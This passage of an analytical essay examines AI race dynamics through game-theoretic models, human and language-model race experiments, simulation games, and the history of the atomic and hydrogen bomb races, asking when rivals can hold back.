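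Under a moratorium that stopped both countries, the laggard would keep its present independence. But if it cheated, it would have no competitor and could expect to build superintelligence itself. In the example above, cheating would be worth 0.55 to the laggard, compared with 0.21 for racing against a leader who was still building carefully. The laggard would therefore comply only if it valued the present situation at more than 0.55, or if it expected others to catch it cheating.

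## Models of races that unfold over time

In the last section's models, each side decides once, but real developers can watch each other, speed up, pause and resume. A developer can therefore slow down on the condition that its rivals do too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* begins from this exchange and tries to explain why coordination is hard even when both sides want it.

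These models measure danger with a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance of disaster is just under 5% in the first year and about 39% over ten years.

### Two firms and a moving safety limit

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh after Amodei's call in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", has the following set-up:

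- Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress.
- Safety, which might mean the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, safety research takes two years to catch up with one year of full-speed development.
- There is no danger while both firms are at or below the safety level. Once the more capable firm passes it, disaster can strike at a hazard rate that may grow with the distance. A pause above the safety level does not end the danger, because the existing systems remain in use.
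- A firm's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at a rate *a*, and its rival's progress at full speed makes them shrink at a rate *b*, which is smaller than *a*. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand. If they are tied below the safety level, they race up to it and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are tied above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless safety is so far behind that waiting isn't worthwhile. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up with the leader, who chooses when to slow down to let that happen.

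According to the overtaking argument, a leader that slows down will be overtaken. Under the pacing strategy, the rival catches up but does not overtake, because once it has caught up it has the same reason to slow down as the leader had. The leader still loses its lead, and a leader far above the safety level may prefer to keep racing to preserve it.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

For simplicity, suppose the hazard has a constant value *h* whenever the frontier is above the safety level, and the two firms are tied exactly at that level. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*) a year and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow faster, at *a* − *b* a year, but may end at any moment.

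A stream of profits that grows at a rate *x*, ends with hazard *h* and loses value at a discount rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* + *h* − *x*) times its current yearly level. So:

- joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))
- joint racing is worth 1/(*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

The left-hand side is the yearly risk that both firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the yearly growth they give up. With *g* = 0.5 and *a* − *b* = 0.10 a year, pacing is worth more than racing once the hazard exceeds 5% a year. If the hazard is 10% and the discount rate is 15%, pacing is worth 10 times current profits and racing is worth 6.7 times.

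With a constant hazard, the discount rate cancels out of the condition, so impatience does not make the firms race. Impatience does matter if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later on.

With the same numbers, firms that are level with each other and have already passed the safety limit should pause only if safety would catch up within about 3.2 years. In a longer pause, they would lose too much growth and spend too long exposed to the danger of their existing systems. A pause is therefore easier to agree on early.

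The firms in the model care only about profit, so killing the population is no worse for them than going bankrupt. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would start pacing at a lower hazard.

### When each strategy is an equilibrium

In this model, the same 5% cutoff determines whether both firms would be better off pacing and whether pacing can be an equilibrium. The two cutoffs could have differed, because one firm might gain by racing alone even when both would be better off pacing. But a firm that breaks away at full speed can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace will last if racing is worth more than pacing. If pacing is worth more, the firms can sustain it with a simple threat to race forever once either of them departs from the plan.

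Racing remains an equilibrium at higher hazards. Suppose we lead by a little and our rival will race whatever we do. If we slow to the speed of safety, we give up (1 − *g*)*a* of growth each year but avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. We lose *b* to the rival's progress either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Slowing down is worthwhile only if *h* is greater than (1 − *g*)*a*. If *a* is 0.30, this upper cutoff is 15% a year.

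| Hazard a year | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing only |

In the middle range, the firms face an ongoing trust dilemma. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, if the rival never slows down, a leader that does ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. A firm that is exactly level with its rival cannot make anyone safer by slowing down alone, because the rival then takes the lead and the danger continues.

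Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 5% to 2% and the higher one from 15% to 6%, because firms then give up much less growth by pacing. If alignment research is making no progress, pacing means stopping, and the cutoffs rise to 10% and 30%. In the model, restraint is therefore least attractive to profit-seeking firms when alignment research is stalled, unless the lack of progress also raises the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as given, so their firms cannot spend money to raise it.

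### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by letting rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay of *L* years, when the firm deploys the model and begins to profit from it. A firm that secretly accelerates from speed *g* to full speed can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out. The rival may then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

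Secrecy makes no difference at the extremes. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even if the delay is very short. Above the upper cutoff, it survives any delay, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even with a secret lead. In between, there is a longest delay at which pacing can last. With the values used above and a discount rate of 15%, their formula gives:

| Hazard a year | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
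|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |

These delays assume that profits grow by only modest percentages a year. If growth, discounting and hazard were all ten times as fast, the delays would be a tenth as long, and a one-year delay would become about five weeks. Companies could also shorten the delay by letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies embed evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

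More transparency is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm fears that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. Suppose the firms plan to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster monitoring makes this less risky by providing proof sooner. When trust is neither very low nor high, somewhat faster monitoring can therefore make the plan fail. If monitoring is faster still, one firm can benefit from stopping first because it expects a sane rival to follow. If monitoring is too slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even when each knows that the other is rational.

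### The suicide region

The finance researcher David Tan reaches a much darker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). The paper gives the mathematics behind the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute described, in which both sides race even though each knows the technology is unsafe.

Suppose two countries are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *k* its system is aligned and it wins a prize *V*, while the other country gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. The expected payoffs are:

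- deploying first: *kV* − (1 − *k*)*D* − *I*
- being second: −(1 − *k*)*D*

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Deploying first is better whenever *kV* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, let *k* be 0.5, *V* 50, *I* 1 and *D* 100. The first country's expected payoff is −26 and the second's is −50. Both expect a loss, but going first is better by 24. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −76 and −100, and going first would still be better by 24. When *D* is 100, a country with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 102, while a country in a race deploys once it is worth more than 2. The suicide region is the range of prize values between 2 and 102, and it widens as *D* grows.

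The algebra is correct, but in both lines somebody deploys an equally dangerous system, so the comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody does. Tan acknowledges this, writing that the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred", because the race is already under way.

We can relax the assumption by letting *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if we wait, and giving a world where nobody deploys a value of 0. Deploying is then better only if

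*kV* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *k*)*D*

The catastrophe cancels out only when *q* is exactly 1. In the example, deploying is the better choice only if *q* exceeds 52%. That threshold rises to 76% if *D* is 200 and to about 95% if *D* is 1,000, so a greater catastrophe does deter a country that thinks its rival might hold back.

This is the main difference from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm's restraint can lead its rival to slow down and so remove the danger. When restraint can't do this, the two models give the same result. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm level with its rival also faces the same danger whether or not it slows down alone, so it races. Tan has in effect described this racing equilibrium and assumed that there is no other. There may be no other for Washington and Beijing, but that depends on how they would respond to each other, which the cancellation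 cannot establish.

Time also plays a smaller part in Tan's model than its continuous-time equations suggest, because the result comes from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. Elsewhere in the model, the chance of alignment rises with time spent on safety research. If waiting delayed the first deployment even slightly, it would therefore make both countries safer, and *D* would matter again.

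The catastrophe also returns if each side thinks it is the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose we give ourselves a 60% chance of building an aligned system and our rival 50%. Going first would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.1 × *D*, or 10 in the example. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It is a formal version of Anthropic's bet, and it implies that the developers most afraid of catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

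Tan concludes that a limited accident, or "warning shot", would not slow the race if it only persuaded people that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But an accident would probably also lower their estimate of *k*, which would reduce the gain from going first. Tan also concludes that inspections could calm a race early on by showing that nobody is close to deploying, but near the end they might panic a country that saw it was about to lose.

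Tan's preferred remedies change the payoffs. A regulator could make developers post a large deposit and forfeit it if they deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from the catastrophe to remove the suicide region completely, and Tan admits nobody could pay that much. Governments could also agree to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 49.5%, which would leave almost no advantage to winning.

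### How much speed comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, presents a quantitative model of a race between three companies. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower company is better prepared when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but it also stays at that level longer. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a company's odds of winning it.

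| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for finishing before the others | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the companies' joint profits. Even owners who cared only about those profits would want the industry to take almost four times as long, if they could bind every company. The rule comes close to a pause, because the companies would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, compared with 50% in the race.

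Gan explains the difference by working out how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. A racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points, which has three parts:

- 0.25 points because profits that arrive later are worth less;
- 0.50 points because each company counts only a third of the danger that it creates for all three;
- 7.5 points because delay gives its competitors a better chance at the prize.

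The common rule requires only the 0.25 points, since a delay that applies to everyone leaves the odds of winning unchanged.

On these figures, companies race mainly because they want to beat each other, and much less because they ignore the danger to others. But the 7.5 comes from Gan's assumption that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, not from a measurement. Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. The split also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the companies already count all the danger they create, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%.

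In this model, if one company adopts the common rule alone, its two competitors cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Restraint by one company therefore does some good, contrary to the strongest form of the overtaking argument. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they would also race faster, and the risk would still be 54%.

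### A pause between countries has a clock

Countries can only adopt a common rule by agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar model to a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up, not the six that the lead suggests.

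That time shrinks if both countries pause but keep installing chips. After 24 months of an honest pause, a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up in less than six months. The leader would have to monitor the follower more and more closely to be sure of catching this in time. In Gan's example, the monitoring becomes more expensive than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries committed to verified safety research during the pause, the pause could last about 25 months.

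Even the longest of these is much shorter than the five-year pause in a plan by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. But Gan assumes that total computing power keeps growing throughout. An agreement that also limited new chips would lengthen these times, though it would give inspectors more to check.

### The hazard rate nobody knows

Models like these can identify conditions for restraint, such as whether rivals respond to each other, how quickly they discover cheating and how much the winner gains. They cannot establish the hazard rate, because they all assume it. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where it is a judgement. When he tries 25% instead, the common rule still reduces the risk, to about 4%, but removing the contest first closes only 69% of the gap. Gan also cites surveys in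 which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5–10%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would make the companies in his model choose the speed he assumes.

The disagreement is wide enough to change which strategies are equilibria. If we spread each figure evenly over Gan's 18 months and compare it with the cutoffs of 5% and 15% from the earlier example, we get:

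| Chance of catastrophe in 18 months | Average hazard a year | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | Racing only |
| 10% | 7% | Both racing and pacing |
| 25% | 19% | Pacing only |
| 75% | 92% | Pacing only |

This comparison is rough because the surveys were not about an 18-month race, and Gan puts most of the danger in the race's last three months. The cutoffs would also change if profits grew faster than in the example.

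Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. Real developers have no record of past catastrophes to estimate it from, and they act on what they believe. A firm that believed the hazard was 3% a year would race even if the true figure were 19%, and a rival that knew the true figure could not get that firm to slow down just by offering to slow down too.

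## Experiments and simulation games

In the models above, a self-interested developer's choice depends largely on how dangerous racing is. An experimenter can test this by varying the danger and seeing whether people choose differently. Economists have run many experiments on tournaments and found that people often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything. But few of those experiments involved a race over several rounds in which the risky move was also the faster one.

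### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, report on a race of this kind. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies competing for "technological supremacy", under these rules:

- In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
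- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round, and after each later one, there is a 20% chance that it ends. The average length is nine rounds, and nobody knows which round will be the last.
- Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 points each.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The chance is the share of rounds in which they played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser never suffers a setback.

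Players could see both sides' previous moves, progress and accumulated risk. They also earned a few points in every round, with the row player's points first:

| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Play Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

In any single round, Unsafe is the better move whatever the opponent does, but the risk of a setback can change this over a whole race. The next table uses Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to calculate the average earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

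| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, a player does better by racing, whichever of the two strategies the opponent chooses. At 60% and 90%, the choice between them is a trust dilemma. A player at 60% should choose Safe only if they are at least 68% confident that the opponent will. At 90%, they need only 3% confidence.

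But players can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one move carries a setback risk of only 10%, and it raises average earnings from 59 points to about 99. The gain is so large because the whole prize goes to whoever is ahead, even if the lead is tiny. Supporters of the overtaking argument often assume something similar about superintelligence, so the experiment's rules build in a disputed premise.

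### What the participants did

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. On average, participants played Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They predicted that people would play Unsafe less at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice of gambles, would affect how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. The 60% and 90% groups played Unsafe at almost exactly the same rate, even though always playing Unsafe was nearly worthless at 90%.

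The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results surprised them. Its members played Unsafe significantly more often than the others in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant in the regressions, which cover the second round onwards and adjust for characteristics such as age and nationality. The researchers recruited the three groups at different times, and 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The groups may therefore have differed in more than the risk they faced.

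The paper's better-known findings are three exploratory patterns, which Fernández Domingos and Han looked for after their registered hypotheses had failed.

The clearest pattern is that players chose Unsafe more often when their opponent had just done so. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. This implies, very roughly, that people played Unsafe 46% of the time after a Safe move and 67% of the time after an Unsafe one. The link is weaker in the preregistered type of model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That model may understate the link, though, because two players who copy each other will also look like a reckless or a careful pair.

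The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

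Finally, people who opened with Unsafe tended to play it more often later, though this link is only marginally significant once the regression includes the opponent's moves and the state of the race. All three patterns are associations. A player's position depends on both players' earlier moves, so the regressions cannot separate the effect of being behind from the effect of those moves.

### A setback that only the winner suffers

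In this experiment, only the winner faced the risk, so losing to a reckless opponent was safe. The loser missed the prize but kept a few points. But if a company lost control of a superintelligence, its more cautious rivals would suffer too.

The participants were willing to take risks that fell entirely on themselves. We might expect people to be even more reckless when others would suffer part of the harm, as companies are in Gan's model. But if a disaster would harm both players, each would have a new reason to want the other to slow down, and copying the other's risky moves might make things worse.

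Changing the rules so that a setback wipes out both players' earnings shows both effects. Under the original rules, with a maximum risk of 60%, a player choosing one strategy for the whole race needed to be 68% confident that the opponent would play Safe before doing the same. If a single draw decides whether disaster strikes, however many players raced, that figure rises to 71%, because a player who holds back can still lose their earnings to a reckless opponent. If each of two tied racers can separately cause the disaster, it falls to 46%, because joining the race now adds to the danger. The implications for superintelligence therefore depend on whether a second racer makes disaster more likely, and an experiment with private risk cannot show how people would respond if it did.

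The stakes were also small. A participant who lost everything in the race lost about £2, and still received a fixed £2 for taking part. People may treat a 60% risk of losing a couple of pounds very differently from even a small risk of death.

### The same race with language models

Researchers can run far more races if AI systems play the companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game. In two-player races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe least often, in 17% of the first five rounds, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, in 83%. Claude Opus 5 played it in 33% and humans in 56%.

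GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human players on this measure, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict each population's next move. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more from one another. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns of play, though about 13% of the sequences fitted none of them. Human participants appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

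A model can also produce sensible-looking moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues checked this by putting 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that is not one of the seven:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
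| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

A player's mistake about who is ahead in the third round can change its next move, and so change every later round. The race may then look like a strategic contest even though one or both players have lost track of it. The seven main models may well follow the game better than Qwen does, especially the larger ones, but the published test of understanding does not cover them.

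The wording of the task also strongly affects how models play. In one test with Qwen, Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told the model different stories about the race. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe, although the rules were identical. Telling models to play as a bold executive instead of a very cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to play. Anyone who uses language models to simulate a race between companies or countries could therefore get nearly any amount of recklessness by describing the players differently.

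Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that extra rivals make a race more dangerous. The races with three to five players are a weak test of this prediction. Only two small OpenAI models took part. One played Unsafe in 16–27% of decisions and the other in 84–87%, and neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a steady rise would have been hard to interpret.

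### 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Simulation games are less controlled than experiments but can model a more detailed world. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. Teams choose policies and decide what AI research to fund, often in secret, while a facilitator judges the consequences, partly by rolling dice. Near the end, one or more teams may be able to deploy "radically transformative AI", the game's most advanced technology. The facilitator then rolls to determine whether each team's system is safe. If any of them is unsafe, the outcome is bad for everyone, so this game includes the shared risk that the £2 race left out.

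*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Races between the companies almost always developed when research was public. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In nearly every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the chance to delay, and no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

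Few games produced an agreement that slowed development or made it a joint project. When the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, usually at least one chose to cheat. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, as Katzke and Futerman feared a desperate rival might. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events.

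But some players held back. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that pausing before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, and that in almost every game at least one team advocated for AI safety. Games also tended to go better when governments coordinated. The facilitators saw restraint earlier in the game, when a pause still left time to test systems and build trust, but not from a team that was ready to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an early pause is also easier to agree on, though the reasons involve profits and the danger of existing systems.

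This evidence is suggestive at best. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and helped write the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence from the others depends on memory. They did prepare their answers separately, before a colleague who had not run any games led them through a comparison.

The design also encourages racing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, because regulators had been slow to catch up with earlier technologies such as cars and social media. The game also has victory conditions and a last turn. A team that waits on the last turn may never win, whereas a real developer that waits can still act the next year. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by hiding when their race would end.

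The players' backgrounds are another reason for caution, though it is hard to say which way they bias the result. Many already worked on AI or were training to, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. One might expect such people to be unusually careful, which makes their refusal to delay more striking, but they may have been acting out how they thought a ruthless company would behave. The facilitators report that the team playing China took safety at least as seriously as the American team. Since most players were educated people from Europe and North America, this is better evidence of how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders than of how those leaders would act.

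### American officials and a Chinese moonshot

RAND has since run a series of shorter exercises in which participants advise the American president during a crisis caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the exercise closest to the overtaking argument. Participants first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company believes it has already reached AGI and wants the government's support.

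Only some participants wanted to race. Those who thought falling behind China was a greater threat than AI itself recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action and were more willing to consider steps that might destabilise relations with China. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage was real.

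This supports the models' implication that people's beliefs about the prize and the danger strongly influence whether they want to race. But all the participants advised the American side, and the exercise ended with their recommendations to the president, so nobody had to decide how China would respond to an offer.

Rich Girven, who works on RAND's series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Other scenarios with published results deal with emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France responded to criminals using AI for cyberattacks. Such exercises may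 help governments prepare, but they do not test whether rivals would race.

### Do rivals always press ahead?

The strongest version of the claim, that rivals always press ahead, is hard to reconcile with how people behave in these games. In the £2 race, players apparently responded to what the other side had just done, and they chose Safe about 40% of the time even though Unsafe was the better move in every single round. Some players of Intelligence Rising paused, and some of RAND's participants preferred an understanding with China.

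The evidence gives much stronger support to a weaker version of the argument, that restraint is fragile. A player who opens cautiously may abandon caution after one risky move by the other side, and a single cheat can undo an agreement. An AI developer who has seen a rival cut corners could fairly say that the experiment describes their position. But it would not show that the rival would have cut corners whatever the developer did, because it suggests that each side's behaviour depends partly on the other's.

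We can't infer from these results how often real governments or companies would hold back. The percentages depend on the payoffs, and changing the prize would probably change them. Changing what the players can do would be more informative. In the £2 race they could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or pay for an inspection. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns to later versions. If people still raced when they could check on each other and knew that both would lose everything in a disaster, that would be much better evidence for the overtaking argument than these games have produced so far.

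## Historical cases of racing and restraint

Governments have made decisions like those in these games, but with far more at stake than a few pounds or a simulated world. Historians have since read many of the records on both sides, so we can check whether the rival built the weapon, how long it took, and whether the people who feared it were right. Those people were often wrong, and not always because they overestimated the threat.

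### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following autumn the German army was running a uranium research programme. Physicists who had fled Hitler reasonably feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, shared this fear. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled convincing himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation, and would never use it.

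According to the historian Mark Walker, German army officials concluded in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. They handed the research to civilians. Germany never attempted the huge industrial effort that a bomb required, and its scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, so most of the American effort, which eventually employed more than 100,000 people, took place after Germany had stopped competing.

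Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, began to suspect that the Germans were not ahead, because the work was taking the Americans so long. In a passage quoted in the profile *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*.

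Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build the bomb first, but the project no longer needed that fear to continue. When Rotblat later asked why they stayed, the most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers if they left.

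The American bomb project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy.

### The hydrogen bomb

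The Soviet Union tested that bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted it would take four or five years, but nearly everyone in Washington was surprised. A secret debate followed about whether to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which might be a thousand times as powerful.

The physicist Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, wrote to Enrico Fermi in 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, nobody could do more than delay it by some years. In 1949 the bomb's advocates argued that the Soviet Union was bound to build one eventually, so holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

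The General Advisory Committee (1949) was a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. All eight members at its October meeting, including its chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but objected that only the means of delivery limited its power, so its use would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale. The same report recommended more work on smaller atomic bombs for the battlefield, so the members were not against nuclear weapons in general.

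Six of the members answered the argument from rivals by saying that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one. They added that if the Soviet Union used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a hydrogen bomb would be. They wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, as an example to others. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

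President Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb programme to go ahead in January 1950. The United States exploded a 10-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans. So this time the rival really was building the weapon. The committee's majority had thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would succeed within a decade, but it succeeded in six years.

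The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he assumes the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In his worst plausible case, it still tests its hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States, alarmed by the Soviet test of August 1953, starts a crash programme with better computers than were available in 1950 and produces its own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. York thought a few months either way would hardly have mattered, because building a large stock of weapons after a prototype usually takes years. In the meantime, the United States would have had plenty of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design.

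York thought it more likely that the Soviet bomb would have come only in 1957 or 1958. Soviet designers had learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed, and the fallout may have given them clues to how that design worked. He also hoped that a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took arms control more seriously than their predecessors, could have negotiated a ban, though he put the chance of that at much less than even.

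Later evidence supports York's pessimistic assumption more than his hopes. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. He also recalled that his colleagues failed to analyse the American fallout because a chemist accidentally poured the sample down the drain.

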